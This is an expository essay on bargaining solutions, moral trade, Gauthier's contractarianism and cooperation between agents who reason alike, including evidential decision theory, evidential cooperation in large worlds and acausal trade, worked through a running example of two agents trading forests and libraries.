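This match depends on how the land is divided. Suppose B has 20 units instead of 10, with the same yields as before. Without a deal, A still plants 10 forests, but B now builds 20 libraries. If they trade, A builds 30 libraries and B plants forests on x units, keeping the other 20 − x for libraries. A gets 3x forests, a gain of 3x − 10. B gets 30 + 20 − x libraries, a gain of 30 − x. The product to maximise is therefore

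(3x − 10)(30 − x).

It is largest when x is 16⅔, so the deal yields 50 forests and 33⅓ libraries. Agents who valued forests and libraries equally would put all 20 of B's units under forest, yielding 60 forests and 30 libraries, so bargaining and convergence now produce different outcomes.

B keeps 3⅓ units for libraries because it gains much less from the trade than A does. If B planted forests everywhere, A would gain 50 and B only 10, a product of 500. At the Nash solution, the gains are 40 and 13⅓, and the product is about 533. Converting one more unit of B's land to forest would add 3 to A's gain and take 1 from B's. Each change is 7.5% of that agent's gain, so the agents trade off forests and libraries as though a library were worth three forests. The deal is efficient for A and B, but someone who valued forests and libraries equally would think it wasteful, since it produces 83⅓ libraries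 and forests in total when 90 are possible.

A slightly better disagreement point for B would have left the original even trade unchanged, but doubling B's land is enough to change the terms. Tomasik argues that bargains inevitably give more weight to parties with more power, however much people would prefer everyone to have an equal say. If A and B had converged, B's extra land would have meant more forests for both of them.

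### From haggling to Nash's solution

Nash's requirements describe where bargaining should end, but not the offers and counter-offers that lead there. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) therefore also derives a solution by modelling the negotiation itself as a game. Economists now often use a later model from *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982), in which two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. The other player can accept a proposal or reject it and make a counter-offer in the next round. Both players lose by delaying, because a slice of pie in the next round is worth only a fraction of the same slice now. This fraction is d₁ for one player and d₂ for the other, and it is higher for a more patient player.

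Each player offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless. Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing, and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 2 could reject an offer and get y a round later, which is worth d₂y now, so player 1 must offer exactly that: 1 − x = d₂y. By the same reasoning, 1 − y = d₁x. Solving these equations gives

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

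Rubinstein proved that this is the only division from which neither player would want to deviate at any stage. If both players have a d of 0.9, the first to propose gets about 53% of the pie, and if both have a d of 0.99, the first gets about 50.3%. Differences in patience matter more than who proposes first. If player 1 has a d of 0.9 and player 2 a d of 0.8, player 1 gets 71%. The division is more unequal when each player loses a fixed amount with each round of delay. If player 1 loses less per round than player 2, player 1 gets the whole pie, and if player 1 loses more, player 1 gets only the amount that player 2 loses per round.

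Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, connected this model to Nash's formula. They studied alternating offers when players are impatient and when talks may break down after a rejection. In both settings, the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes negligible, as long as the utilities reflect that pressure and the disagreement point suits the setting.

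In the version of the example with 20 units, suppose each rejected offer carries a 10% chance that the talks collapse for good, leaving 10 forests and 20 libraries. A's best proposal is then about 52.1 forests and 32.6 libraries, and B's is about 47.9 forests and 34.0 libraries. If the risk is only 1%, A proposes about 50.2 and 33.3, and B proposes about 49.8 and 33.4. In each case, moving from A's proposal to B's multiplies A's gain over the collapse outcome by the chance that talks survive a rejection and divides B's gain by the same number, so both proposals have the same product of gains. They lie on either side of the deal with the largest product and approach it as the risk falls.

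The outcome is less predictable if the parties can help or hurt each other while they negotiate, as an employer and a union can during a dispute. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* (Busch and Wen, 1995) models this with a game that the players play in each round that ends without agreement. When the players are patient enough, the model can have many equilibria. In some of them, the players delay agreement and waste part of what they could have shared, even though they are fully rational and informed.

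Nash's requirements are also open to dispute. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, showed that a different set of four requirements leads to a different unique solution. Their rule gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal. If B has 20 units of land, A could gain at most 53⅓ forests and B at most 26⅔ libraries. The rule gives each party 60% of its maximum gain, which brings the totals to 42 forests and 36 libraries. If the two swap plot for plot until A runs out of land, as tacit bargainers might, they reach yet another efficient deal.

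| Outcome when B has 20 units | Forests | Libraries |
|---|---|---|
| No deal | 10 | 20 |
| Nash's solution | 50 | 33⅓ |
| Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution | 42 | 36 |
| Plot for plot | 30 | 40 |
| Both agents value forests and libraries equally | 60 | 30 |

If the agents had 10 units each, all three deals would be 30 forests and 30 libraries. A and B would then be mirror images, so any efficient rule that treated them alike would have to produce the same deal.

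### Moral trade

The parties to a bargain may differ about morality as well as about what they want for themselves. In Ord's main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer on farms. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. They agree that Paul will stop eating meat as long as Victoria gives 1% of her income to fight poverty. The diet is a small sacrifice for Paul, and he thinks several hundred extra dollars a year for the poor are well worth it. Victoria roughly doubles what she does for animals at a modest cost.

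Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. His definition excludes a swap of a car for a website redesign between two charities, even if their directors have different moral views, because the charities' different needs make the swap possible. It includes cases where only one party has a moral motive, as when Victoria pays someone to give up meat.

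People can make a moral trade even if they are on opposite sides of an issue. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The donations would largely cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam, which both support. The trade can still work if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other, each sees the two donations together as worth $500 to their own side. Both will still prefer to give the $2,000 to Oxfam if they think a dollar does more than a quarter as much good there as it would for their own side.

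Voters have made trades like these. During the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections, websites matched people in different states who wanted to swap votes. In 2000, an Al Gore supporter in a safe state could agree to vote for Ralph Nader if a Nader supporter in a swing state voted for Gore. Gore gained a vote where it might decide the election, and Nader still got a vote toward the 5% of the national total he needed to qualify for federal funding. A later website, Repledge, planned to match donations to the Republicans with donations to the Democrats and send both to charity, but it closed before any trades took place.

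Ord thinks the biggest practical obstacle to moral trade is trust. Victoria can't easily check what Paul eats. She also has to trust that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian without the deal, and Paul may not know this himself. Ord calls this "counterfactual trust", and it is seldom a problem in ordinary trade, because buyers know a greengrocer wouldn't give them the vegetables for free. Contracts don't help, and the problem is worse in long-running deals, because nobody knows what Paul would have been eating in ten years' time. If moral trade became common, some people might start eating meat in the hope that someone would pay them to stop.

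Victoria is in effect trying to find out whether Paul's conduct depends on her money, and so whether they have a bargain at all. If Paul was already coming to care about animals, Victoria has paid for something she would have got anyway. The trade may also change Paul's values. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just things, even if at first they do them for the wrong reasons. After some years without meat, Paul might develop compassion for animals and no longer want Victoria's money, much as A might grow fond of the libraries it builds for B.

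### When values differ too little

People with different values can often gain from trade because each can give up what they care about less. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe an arborist and a baker who both claim a rare orange. They think they must either fight over it or split it evenly until they realise that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. Suppose the whole orange is worth 1 to each of them. If both valued the seeds and the rind equally, they could get at most 0.5 each. If the seeds made up three quarters of the value for the arborist, and the rind three quarters for the baker, they could get 0.75 each. If the arborist cared only about the seeds and the baker only about the rind, they could get 1 each.

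London and Mohseni prove that in a symmetrical bargaining problem, the parties' expected gains from dealing with its parts separately increase as the parties' priorities become less correlated. The proof assumes that making more deals possible never leaves a party worse off if the disagreement point stays the same. Nash's solution doesn't guarantee this, so the result is most reliable in the symmetrical case.

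Unlike the orange, a forest or a library can be valued by both agents without being used up. In the earlier version with 10 units each, suppose each agent values the other's favourite at a fraction w of its own. A deal trebles what each agent gets when w is one fifth, and also when w is −½, meaning that for A each library offsets the value of half a forest. There is no gain when w is −1, because the agents' values are then exactly opposed, or when w is above one third, because neither agent then needs a deal.

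Agents with similar values can also have little to trade, even when each is far from satisfied with what the other wants. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill call this a "narcissism of small differences". Suppose Annie and Bob both think worship matters most, but they worship different gods, while Claudia mainly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob seem to have more in common with each other than with Claudia, but either could probably make a better deal with her, because nobody can worship both gods at once.

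The same could happen to A and B. Suppose A wants only oak forests and B wants only pine forests. Each has 10 units of land, and each unit can grow three forests of either kind. Without trading, each can grow 30 forests of the kind it wants. Every extra oak forest would mean one fewer pine forest for B, so no trade would benefit both, even though they agree that land should be forest.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this matters most for views on which twice the resources are always twice as good. People who hold two such views may each have a very specific idea of the best use of a galaxy, and a galaxy shared between them may be worth little more to either side than half a galaxy of its own. Trade works better if one side is easier to satisfy. People with common-sense ideas of a good life might be content with the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to utilitarians who want as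 much happiness as possible. Trade also works better if the same resources can serve both views. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might agree to create a society that is both very blissful and very wise.

### Morality as a bargain

Moral trade takes people's moral views as given. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that morality itself is what rational people would agree to in a bargain. His agents try to satisfy their own preferences and take no interest in one another's. Like A and B before their trade, they often do the best they can alone and end up worse off than they need be. They therefore have reason to accept limits on how they pursue their own ends, and Gauthier identifies these limits with morality. He calls a perfectly competitive market a "morally free zone" because he thinks self-interested choices there would already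 lead to an efficient outcome, so agents wouldn't need the limits.

Gauthier also says what the terms would be. Each party first claims the most it could get without leaving the other worse off than with no deal, and then both concede. The rational deal makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. With two parties, this amounts to Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule. With 20 units of land for B, A would claim 63⅓ forests and B would claim 46⅔ libraries. At 42 forests and 36 libraries, each has conceded 40% of the gain it claimed. Gauthier adds that neither may start from a position it secured by making the other worse off, which excludes gains made through threats from the bargain.

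Gauthier's claim is about what rational agents would accept, so no such negotiation needs to have taken place. A and B could each work out the terms separately, and in that sense they would converge on a belief about what a fair deal is. But their final values would differ as much as before, and each would keep to the terms only with partners it expected to do the same. If Gauthier is right, people could agree on every principle of morality without converging on anything they want for its own sake.

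A major objection is that rational agents would make this bargain and then break it. Hobbes attributed the point to a "Foole" who sees that keeping promises is often useful but asks why anyone should keep one when breaking it is more useful. In the original example, B gets 30 libraries by keeping the deal and 40 by cheating. By the same reasoning that led B to make the deal, it seems B should cheat.

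Gauthier replies that B should choose what kind of agent to be before it chooses what to do. He compares a "straightforward maximiser", which cheats whenever cheating benefits it, with a "constrained maximiser", which keeps fair deals with those it expects to do the same. He thinks people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty, and an agent known to cheat gets fewer offers.

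The reply depends on how well agents can judge one another. Suppose half of B's potential partners are constrained. Two constrained agents recognise each other and trade 80% of the time, and otherwise make no deal. A constrained agent mistakes a cheat for an honest partner 20% of the time, in which case it does its part and gets nothing back. With the numbers from the example, B can expect 17 libraries if it is constrained and 13 if it is straightforward. If the probabilities were 60% and 40%, B could expect 14 libraries if constrained and 16 if straightforward, so the Foole would be right.

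Even where the numbers support Gauthier, they support only the claim that agents do better if they are disposed to keep deals. Once A has built the libraries and can no longer respond, B would still do better by cheating. Gauthier holds that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. His critics deny this, because a person can benefit from being disposed to do something irrational. For example, someone might deter thieves by being disposed to chase them whatever the danger, but it would still be foolish to chase one over a cliff.

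Gauthier accepts another consequence that many readers find more troubling. If morality consists of terms that benefit every party, it does not protect those who have nothing to offer, and he acknowledges that animals and some severely disabled people fall outside it. A builds libraries in exchange for forests, so it has no reason to build one for a neighbour without land, whereas an agent who valued libraries for their own sake would build it anyway.

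## Cooperation between agents who reason alike

Gauthier's agents keep their deals because others can partly judge what kind of agent they are. Suppose instead that A and B know nothing of each other's conduct. They live on separate islands and can never communicate, so they can't propose or enforce a trade. Each must decide, once, how to use its 10 units of land. A still wants forests and B still wants libraries, on either island, and each knows what the other wants. They might still cooperate if they reason in similar ways, because each could then treat its own decision as evidence of the other's.

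### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Each agent can serve its own values or the other's, so there are four possible results.

| | B plants forests | B builds libraries |
|---|---|---|
| A builds libraries | 30 forests, 30 libraries | no forests, 40 libraries |
| A plants forests | 40 forests, no libraries | 10 forests, 10 libraries |

Whatever B does, A gets 10 more forests by planting its own land than by building libraries. B faces the mirror image of this choice. If both choose on that basis, they get 10 each, although they could have had 30. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which the helpful option is "cooperating" and the other is "defecting".

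Now suppose A and B are computer programs with the same code, except that "forest" and "library" are swapped. The same code facing a mirror-image problem gives a mirror-image answer, so either both cooperate or both defect. A therefore only has to compare 30 forests with 10.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter extended this reasoning to people in a 1983 *Scientific American* column. He proposed that players who know they reason alike should choose the option that is best if all of them choose it, which he called "superrationality". The players need not be copies. If a problem has one rational answer, and everyone knows that everyone is rational, each player can predict what the others will do by working out the answer. Hofstadter compared this to long division, where pupils can expect to get the same result even though they don't choose it.

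He also tried the idea on 20 friends and acquaintances, each of whom made a single choice to cooperate or defect that applied to their pairings with all the others. Two cooperators earned $3 each from their pairing and two defectors $1 each, while a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 and the cooperator earned nothing. Fourteen people defected and earned $43 each. The six cooperators earned $15 each, and everyone would have earned $57 if all had cooperated. So clever people who think hard about the same problem don't always reach the same answer, which is a difficulty for any argument that relies on shared rationality alone.

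Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, prefers to rely on similarity because nobody outside a thought experiment can guarantee that everyone is rational. In correlated choice, two people's decisions are statistically linked because they reason in similar ways, though neither affects the other. The link is nearly perfect for copies who differ only in a childhood memory or in the typeface of their instructions, and it weakens as the differences start to affect how they reason.

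A player can't easily exploit the link between similar players' decisions. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis, who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. The same reasoning would lead a similar player called Dana to make an exception for herself, so Dennis's decision to defect is evidence that the others will defect too.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

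Real agents are seldom exact copies, so A needs a way to reason about partial similarity. Let p be the probability that B plants forests if A builds libraries, and q the probability that B plants forests if A plants forests. A expects 30p forests if it builds libraries. If it plants, it expects 10 forests of its own and 30q from B. Building libraries is better when

30p > 10 + 30q, which means p − q > 1/3.

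If B is a near-copy that matches A's choice 95% of the time, p is 0.95 and q is 0.05. A then expects 28.5 forests from building libraries and 11.5 from planting. If B is a stranger, with p at 0.5 and q at 0.4, A expects 15 from building libraries and 22 from planting. When B is equally likely to match A whichever option A takes, A should cooperate if that probability is above two thirds. Oesterheld's general rule is that two agents in this position should cooperate if the help each can give is worth more than what it gives up divided by p − q.

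This reasoning follows evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the act it would be happiest to learn it had chosen, counting everything the act is evidence for. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about. A's choice has no effect on B, so a causal decision theorist uses the same probability, r, that B plants forests, whichever act A chooses. A then expects 30r from building libraries and 10 + 30r from planting, so planting is better by 10 whatever r is, even if B is an exact copy of A.

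The dispute goes back to Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a closed box if it predicts that a person will take only that box, and leaves it empty if it predicts that the person will also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both yields a thousand dollars more, yet people who take only the closed box nearly always leave richer. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis argued that a prisoner with a similar partner faces the same choice, with the partner's decision in place of the prediction. Lewis would have taken both boxes, and he thought it rational to defect. In a 2009 survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30% favoured two boxes and 20% favoured one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favour two.

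Causal decision theorists point to cases in which acting on the evidence looks foolish. Suppose a gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people more likely to chew gum, which gives some protection against them. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing helps everyone, but most chewers have the gene, so starting to chew is bad news about a person's genes. Someone who gave up gum to avoid that news would still have the same genes. On the causal view, A makes the same mistake if it builds libraries in the hope that B is planting forests, because A can no more control how B thinks than a person can control their genes.

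One reply is that evidential reasoning, properly done, also recommends chewing the gum. If the gene works by giving people an urge to chew, a person who notices the urge already has evidence of the gene, and chewing adds no more. In Reichenbach's terms, the urge screens off the choice from the gene. A has no such early sign of how B will decide, because the best evidence of where their shared way of reasoning leads is A's own conclusion. Oesterheld adds that the two correlations differ in kind. A gene influences a choice, whereas two near-copies carry out the same reasoning. Some decision theories, including Wolfgang Spohn's version of causal decision theory and Eliezer Yudkowsky's "timeless" decision theory, recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with a near-copy.

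Causal decision theory also faces awkward cases. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, an online list of objections and replies, includes one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. A person must take one of two bets on the proposition that the past was such as to cause them to take the second bet. The first bet pays $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if false. The second pays $1 if true and loses $10 if false. Causal reasoning recommends the first bet because it has the better result whether the proposition is true or false. But taking the first bet shows that the proposition is false, so anyone who takes it loses $1, while anyone who takes the second wins $1. Some causal decision theorists doubt that this is a genuine decision, since the bet concerns the choice itself. Neither side has a conclusive argument, and A's decision to build libraries depends on which side is right.

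The two theories agree more often when agents can plan ahead. If someone were going to copy A tonight and make the copies play tomorrow, a causal decision theorist would advise A to turn itself into a cooperator today, because this would cause the copies to cooperate. The advice doesn't apply to agents who already exist on a distant island.

### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

Oesterheld thinks that correlated choice seldom matters between people on Earth, because they usually know so much about each other already that their own decisions add little evidence about what others will do. His argument concerns agents beyond anyone's reach. If space is infinite, or there are many universes, there are probably vast numbers of these agents, and some of them think about cooperation much as people here do. A person who promotes the values of distant agents then has evidence that distant agents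 are promoting that person's values. Oesterheld called this multiverse-wide superrationality, and later writers call it evidential cooperation in large worlds, or ECL.

He imagines someone who cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a world with little suffering left. She can do one more unit of good by her own values, or a hundred units for agents elsewhere who value art, science and happy societies. Elsewhere, an agent who cares mainly about art and interesting things lives in a world already full of them, but also full of misery that this agent could easily relieve. If the two reason alike, each has reason to promote what the other values.

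The cooperation works only if the participants care about places they can't reach, as A cares about forests on B's island, and if others can guess what they want and provide it. In an example from *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, an agent wants to eat ice cream, and nobody in another universe can help.

Participants must also have different final values while reasoning alike about decisions. If good reasoning about decisions led every agent to the same values, they would have nothing to exchange. Oesterheld replies that a decision theory describes how to pursue goals and doesn't determine which goals to have. Twenty sadists who could each win hours of torture would have the same reason to cooperate as 20 people playing for money. He also observes that Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik have considerably different values but agree that decisions should take more than causal effects into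 account. Two people are a small sample, but ECL needs only some agents who have converged on a way of making decisions while holding different values.

Oesterheld thinks that participants deciding how much to help each other should all maximise the same compromise utility function, a weighted sum of everyone's utility functions. He draws on a theorem by John Harsanyi. With 10 units of land each, A and B would both maximise F + L, the utility function they would have had if their values had converged.

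An agent might want to give its own values extra weight. Suppose A, who favours forests, has one more plot, which yields 1 forest or 1.2 libraries, and B, who favours libraries, has one that yields 1 library or 1.2 forests. If each counts the other's favourite at 0.8 of its own, producing 1.2 of the other's favourite is worth only 0.96 to the helper, so each uses its plot for its own favourite and gets 1 of it. With equal weights, each would help the other and get 1.2. Oesterheld argues from such cases that biased weights leave gains unused, though he has no general proof.

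Agents who reason alike may also help each other when the help can't be returned. In one of Oesterheld's examples, the players stand in a long line without knowing their positions. Each can take $2 or give $5 to the player behind. The player behind can't give anything back, but the player in front is in much the same situation and will probably make the same choice, so giving is evidence of receiving $5. If the players knew their positions, the first would take the $2, since nobody is in front to give them anything. The second could foresee this and do the same, and so on down the line.

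Similarity may run in only one direction. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* considers a case where Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's about Charlie's, and Charlie's about Alice's. It recommends that Alice help Charlie. If she adopts the policy of helping whoever's choice is evidence about hers, this suggests that Bob has adopted it too, and he would then help Alice even though she helps Charlie and not him.

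Participants can safely exclude agents who don't cooperate on these grounds at all, because that rule would never exclude a participant. Narrower exclusions are risky. For example, a civilisation that destroys a weaker one it has just discovered gains evidence that stronger civilisations would do the same to it.

### Weak correlation

A's choice may tell it very little about any one stranger. A p − q of 0.01, for example, is far below the one third A needs with a single partner. Oesterheld replies that the number of agents makes up for this. Suppose the choices of 99.99% of agents are uncorrelated with a person's, but her cooperating makes each of the remaining billion 1% more likely to cooperate. She can then expect 10 million more cooperators.

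The example of the forests and libraries shows what this reply leaves out. Suppose there are a thousand distant agents like B, and A's building libraries raises the probability that each plants forests by one percentage point. A can expect ten more of them to plant, which adds 300 forests, while A gives up only 10 of its own. But A's choice is also evidence about agents who share its values. If there are a thousand of those too, with the same weak correlation, ten more of them will build libraries, and A loses another 100 forests. A still gains 190 forests overall. If the correlation with agents like itself were four percentage points, however, A would lose 400 forests through them and should plant.

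Thus the correlation can be arbitrarily weak, provided there are enough agents and A's correlation with agents who have different values is not too much weaker than its correlation with agents who share its values. When both kinds of agent are equally common and very numerous, A's correlation with those who have different values must be more than a third of its correlation with those who share its values. This is equivalent to the earlier two-agent threshold, because in that case the only agent with A's values was A itself.

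The remaining worry is that agents who reason most like A will also tend to value what A values. Oesterheld doubts that correlation is confined to such near-copies, because agents with very different goals can use the same decision theory. He concedes that there is no settled way to measure these correlations. He also doesn't think many agents will do the opposite of what A does. Opposition can't be widespread in any case, because two agents who both do the opposite of a third act alike.

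According to *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, this isn't a Pascal's mugging if the agents' choices are mostly independent given A's. In a Pascal's mugging, a tiny chance of an enormous benefit dictates what a person does. But someone who draws many balls from a box, each with a one in a thousand chance of being blue, can be confident of drawing some blue ones. A would face a Pascal's mugging if A had a small chance of being linked to all the agents at once and otherwise no link to any.

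A similar calculation might persuade someone who leans towards causal decision theory to cooperate. In the example, if A builds libraries, it loses 10 forests if the causal theory is right and gains 190 if the evidential theory is right. An agent that weighs the theories by their probability would cooperate if it gave the evidential theory more than a 5% chance. William MacAskill and colleagues call this argument the evidentialist's wager. With more agents, the required probability shrinks towards zero. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* accepts that the charge of mugging then applies to anyone who is nearly certain of the causal theory and cooperates only because of the wager.

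### Whether correlated cooperation is trade

A and B have different values, and each gains from an arrangement in which they serve each other's values, as in a trade. But B doesn't plant forests in response to anything A does or offers. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* distinguishes ECL from acausal trade because ECL relies on direct correlation. In acausal trade, agents who can't communicate act on predictions of how each other's conduct depends on their own. A trader acts because it expects the other to do something in return, while an ECL participant acts because it thinks its own choice makes a similar choice elsewhere more likely.

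Traders want reports on each other because these let them reward partners and punish cheats. Agents who cooperate because their choices are correlated have reason to avoid such reports, which can end their cooperation. Oesterheld describes a postal worker who reads the players' postcards and tells each one, with near-perfect accuracy, what the others will choose. Once A has learned that B will plant forests, A's own choice tells it nothing further about B, so p and q are both close to 1 and A does better by planting. Planting is also better for A if it learns that B will build libraries. A could avoid this problem by committing beforehand to ignore such reports. Decision theorists call an agent "updateless" if it always acts as it would have committed to act before it learned its situation.

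Deception also works differently between agents who reason alike. An ordinary trader who can convincingly fake 30 libraries saves the cost of building them. But if A and B reason alike, A's decision to put up empty shells is evidence that B is planting fake trees.

In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) accepts that nobody negotiates in ECL but thinks the participants still face a bargaining problem, because they have to select one compromise among many. He gives each agent a utility function, a set of possible actions and a disagreement point. He mostly assumes that contributions add up, so that the good one agent does for another doesn't depend on what anyone else does. This is plausible for agents who can't interact, but it excludes some agents, such as one who cares about average happiness across the universe.

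In one of his examples, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5. Each unit spent on Alice's goals is worth 1 to her. Spending on Bob's goals has diminishing returns in each place, so x units spent in one place are worth √(2x) to him. If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets about 3.16. The last few units Bob spends on his own side add little for him, while the first few units spent on his goals on Alice's side would add more. Both could therefore gain if each spent something on the other's goals. Under Nash's solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals and the rest on Alice's, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.85. Other divisions would also leave both better off, and Alice can't tell from correlation alone which of them Bob has in mind.

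Treutlein makes this point precise using Spohn's concept of dependency equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, each agent's action is a best reply to what the others do. In a dependency equilibrium, the agents share a belief about how likely each combination of actions is, and every action they might take is at least as good as any alternative when each is judged by what the others are likely to do given that action. Mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is a dependency equilibrium if the players believe that their choices almost always match. Treutlein proves that any outcome that is better for everyone than a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium.

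When B has 20 units of land, this result covers all three deals from the earlier comparison, which produce 50 forests and 33⅓ libraries, 42 forests and 36 libraries, or 30 forests and 40 libraries. A builds 30 libraries in each deal. B must choose whether to plant forests on 16⅔, 14 or 10 units, and A makes no similar choice from which B could infer what to expect. The agents' similarity therefore gives them a reason to cooperate but doesn't determine which deal they make.

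Oesterheld's compromise function leaves the same gap. Treutlein proves that, where the possible trade-offs are smooth, participants reach an efficient outcome only if they all maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions. They still need to choose the weights, and utility functions have no common unit for comparing them. One method that Oesterheld considers promising rescales every utility function so that it varies equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein objects that this can make a participant worse off than no compromise at all. In his counterexample, the first agent can give up 1 to benefit the second by 3, while the second is already doing what is best for both and has nothing to offer in return. Maximising the rescaled sum requires the first agent to give up the 1, which it has no reason to do.

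Treutlein would rather choose the outcome directly and thinks Nash's solution could serve as a focal point, an option that agents select because they expect others to find it too. Nash's solution benefits everyone, follows from a few requirements that many agents might accept, and results from models of alternating offers. Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule is harder to justify for more than two parties, and it can treat shared values oddly. If two agents with the same values and a third with different ones divide a surplus of 1, the rule gives half to the shared values, as though only one agent held them, whereas Nash's solution gives them two thirds.

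The case for a focal point is weaker than the case against rescaling. Treutlein notes that searches for Nash's solution turn up more than ten times as many papers as searches for its rival, but he admits that Nash was more famous and published first. The preferences of economists on one planet are also limited evidence of what distant minds would find natural. Focal points can depend on trivial features, as in Schelling's experiment with heads and tails. B might equally settle on swapping plot for plot.

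It is also unclear what the disagreement point should be when there are no negotiations that could fail. Treutlein's natural candidate is the outcome in which each agent pursues only its own values, but he shows that some groups may then have no stable compromise. Two agents who cooperate may harm a third so badly that it would have preferred no cooperation, and any compromise that compensates the third may give the other two a reason to leave. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* mentions unpublished work arguing that differences between agents' options make ECL irrelevant. Its own answer is that agents with different concrete options can still make the same abstract commitment, to do their best for the combined values of everyone they cooperate with. A reader's comment on the page objects that when the time comes to act, an agent's decision may be evidence only about others in the same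 concrete situation, and not about those who once made a similar commitment.

Treutlein goes further and denies any principled distinction between ECL and acausal trade. To estimate p and q, A has to work out what a similar but not identical mind would do, while that mind is trying to work out the same thing about A. A's view of how it would respond to B can then affect what it should expect of B, so forming the beliefs is already part of making the choice. This argument is persuasive for agents whose situations differ, but less so for exact mirror images, who can skip the modelling and compare 30 with 10.

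ECL thus resembles bargaining, even though nobody can make an offer or hold out for more. If the participants use Nash's solution, B's extra land improves B's terms just as it would in a negotiation. A's final values also do not change. It builds libraries for the sake of forests, even though the libraries do not cause the forests to exist.

### Rawls's original position

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society from an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their class, talents and idea of a good life. He argues in section 24 that the same arguments would convince all the parties, since they don't know how they differ and are equally rational and in the same situation. They therefore have no basis for bargaining in the usual sense, and one person picked at random could choose for all. Rawls imagines a referee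 who carries proposals between them, but says the referee is superfluous because their deliberations must be alike.

In *Contracts and Choices* (1980), the philosopher Jean Hampton argued that Rawls's agreement behind the veil of ignorance is one person's choice and not a real contract. Rawls had defended the word "agreement" by arguing that each party binds itself knowing that the others do too, and that all must be able to live with the result. But no party gives anything up to secure another's consent. The parties converge on principles of justice but not on final values, since each will discover its own idea of a good life once the veil lifts.

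A and B are close to this position when each has 10 units of land. Either could work out the even split alone, and any argument one found for better terms would serve the other equally well. When B has 20 units, they differ in a way that matters, and both know it. Suppose instead that a party behind a veil of ignorance thought it equally likely to turn out to be A or B, and counted a forest for A as equal to a library for B. If it maximised its expected result, it would choose 60 forests and 30 libraries. Rawls's parties are more cautious and choose what is best for the worst-off position, although he measures this by rights, income and opportunities rather than by utility. On the scale used here, they would choose 37.5 of each. Neither answer depends on what A and B could get without a deal.

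Updateless agents reason partly as if behind the veil of ignorance. Oesterheld imagines two agents who will each control half the output of a machine that makes cakes in only one flavour, which neither agent knows yet. One likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each will be able to send one cake to itself or 1.2 cakes to the other. If they commit now to send everything to whichever of them prefers the flavour, each has an even chance of getting 2.2 cakes worth 2 apiece, for an expected value of 2.2. The expected value would be only 1.5 if each kept its own output, and 1.8 if each always gave it away. Once the flavour is known, one of them will get nothing and wish it had not agreed.

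An agent that had always been updateless would keep the commitment, and it would have little to bargain over as long as the two possibilities looked alike to it at the start. But Treutlein points out that even such an agent starts with some beliefs about its prospects, and will join a compromise only if it expects to gain given those beliefs. If B has always known that it has twice as much land as A, committing early gives it no reason to ignore that knowledge.

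## Agreement through predicting the other agent

Suppose A and B are still on separate islands and can't communicate, but each knows how the other makes decisions. B has decided to plant forests if it predicts that A will build libraries, and to build libraries otherwise. If A knows this, it has a reason to build libraries. This would be acausal trade, because each acts on a prediction of how the other's actions depend on its own.

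B's model of A links the two decisions, unlike in correlated choice, so the agents may think quite differently from each other. B could be a committee that follows a rulebook, as long as the rulebook requires it to find out what A will do.

*Acausal trade*, the introduction to a series of posts on the subject, describes a simple model in which agents occupy separate rooms. They never interact and may not know whether the other rooms are occupied, but each can give up some of its own utility to raise the utility of an agent elsewhere. A therefore has to consider both whether B exists and whether B would predict A correctly. Let e be the probability that B exists, and c the probability that B's prediction is correct if it does. A expects 30ec forests if it builds libraries and 10 + 30e(1 − c) if it plants. Building libraries is better when

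e(2c − 1) > 1/3.

B's predictions must be right more than two thirds of the time if B certainly exists, as with correlated choice, and more than five sixths of the time if B has only an even chance of existing. A causal decision theorist would plant forests anyway, as in the earlier cases. If A tried to deceive B by planning to cooperate and then changing its mind at the last moment, a good predictor would foresee that too.

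### Programs that read each other

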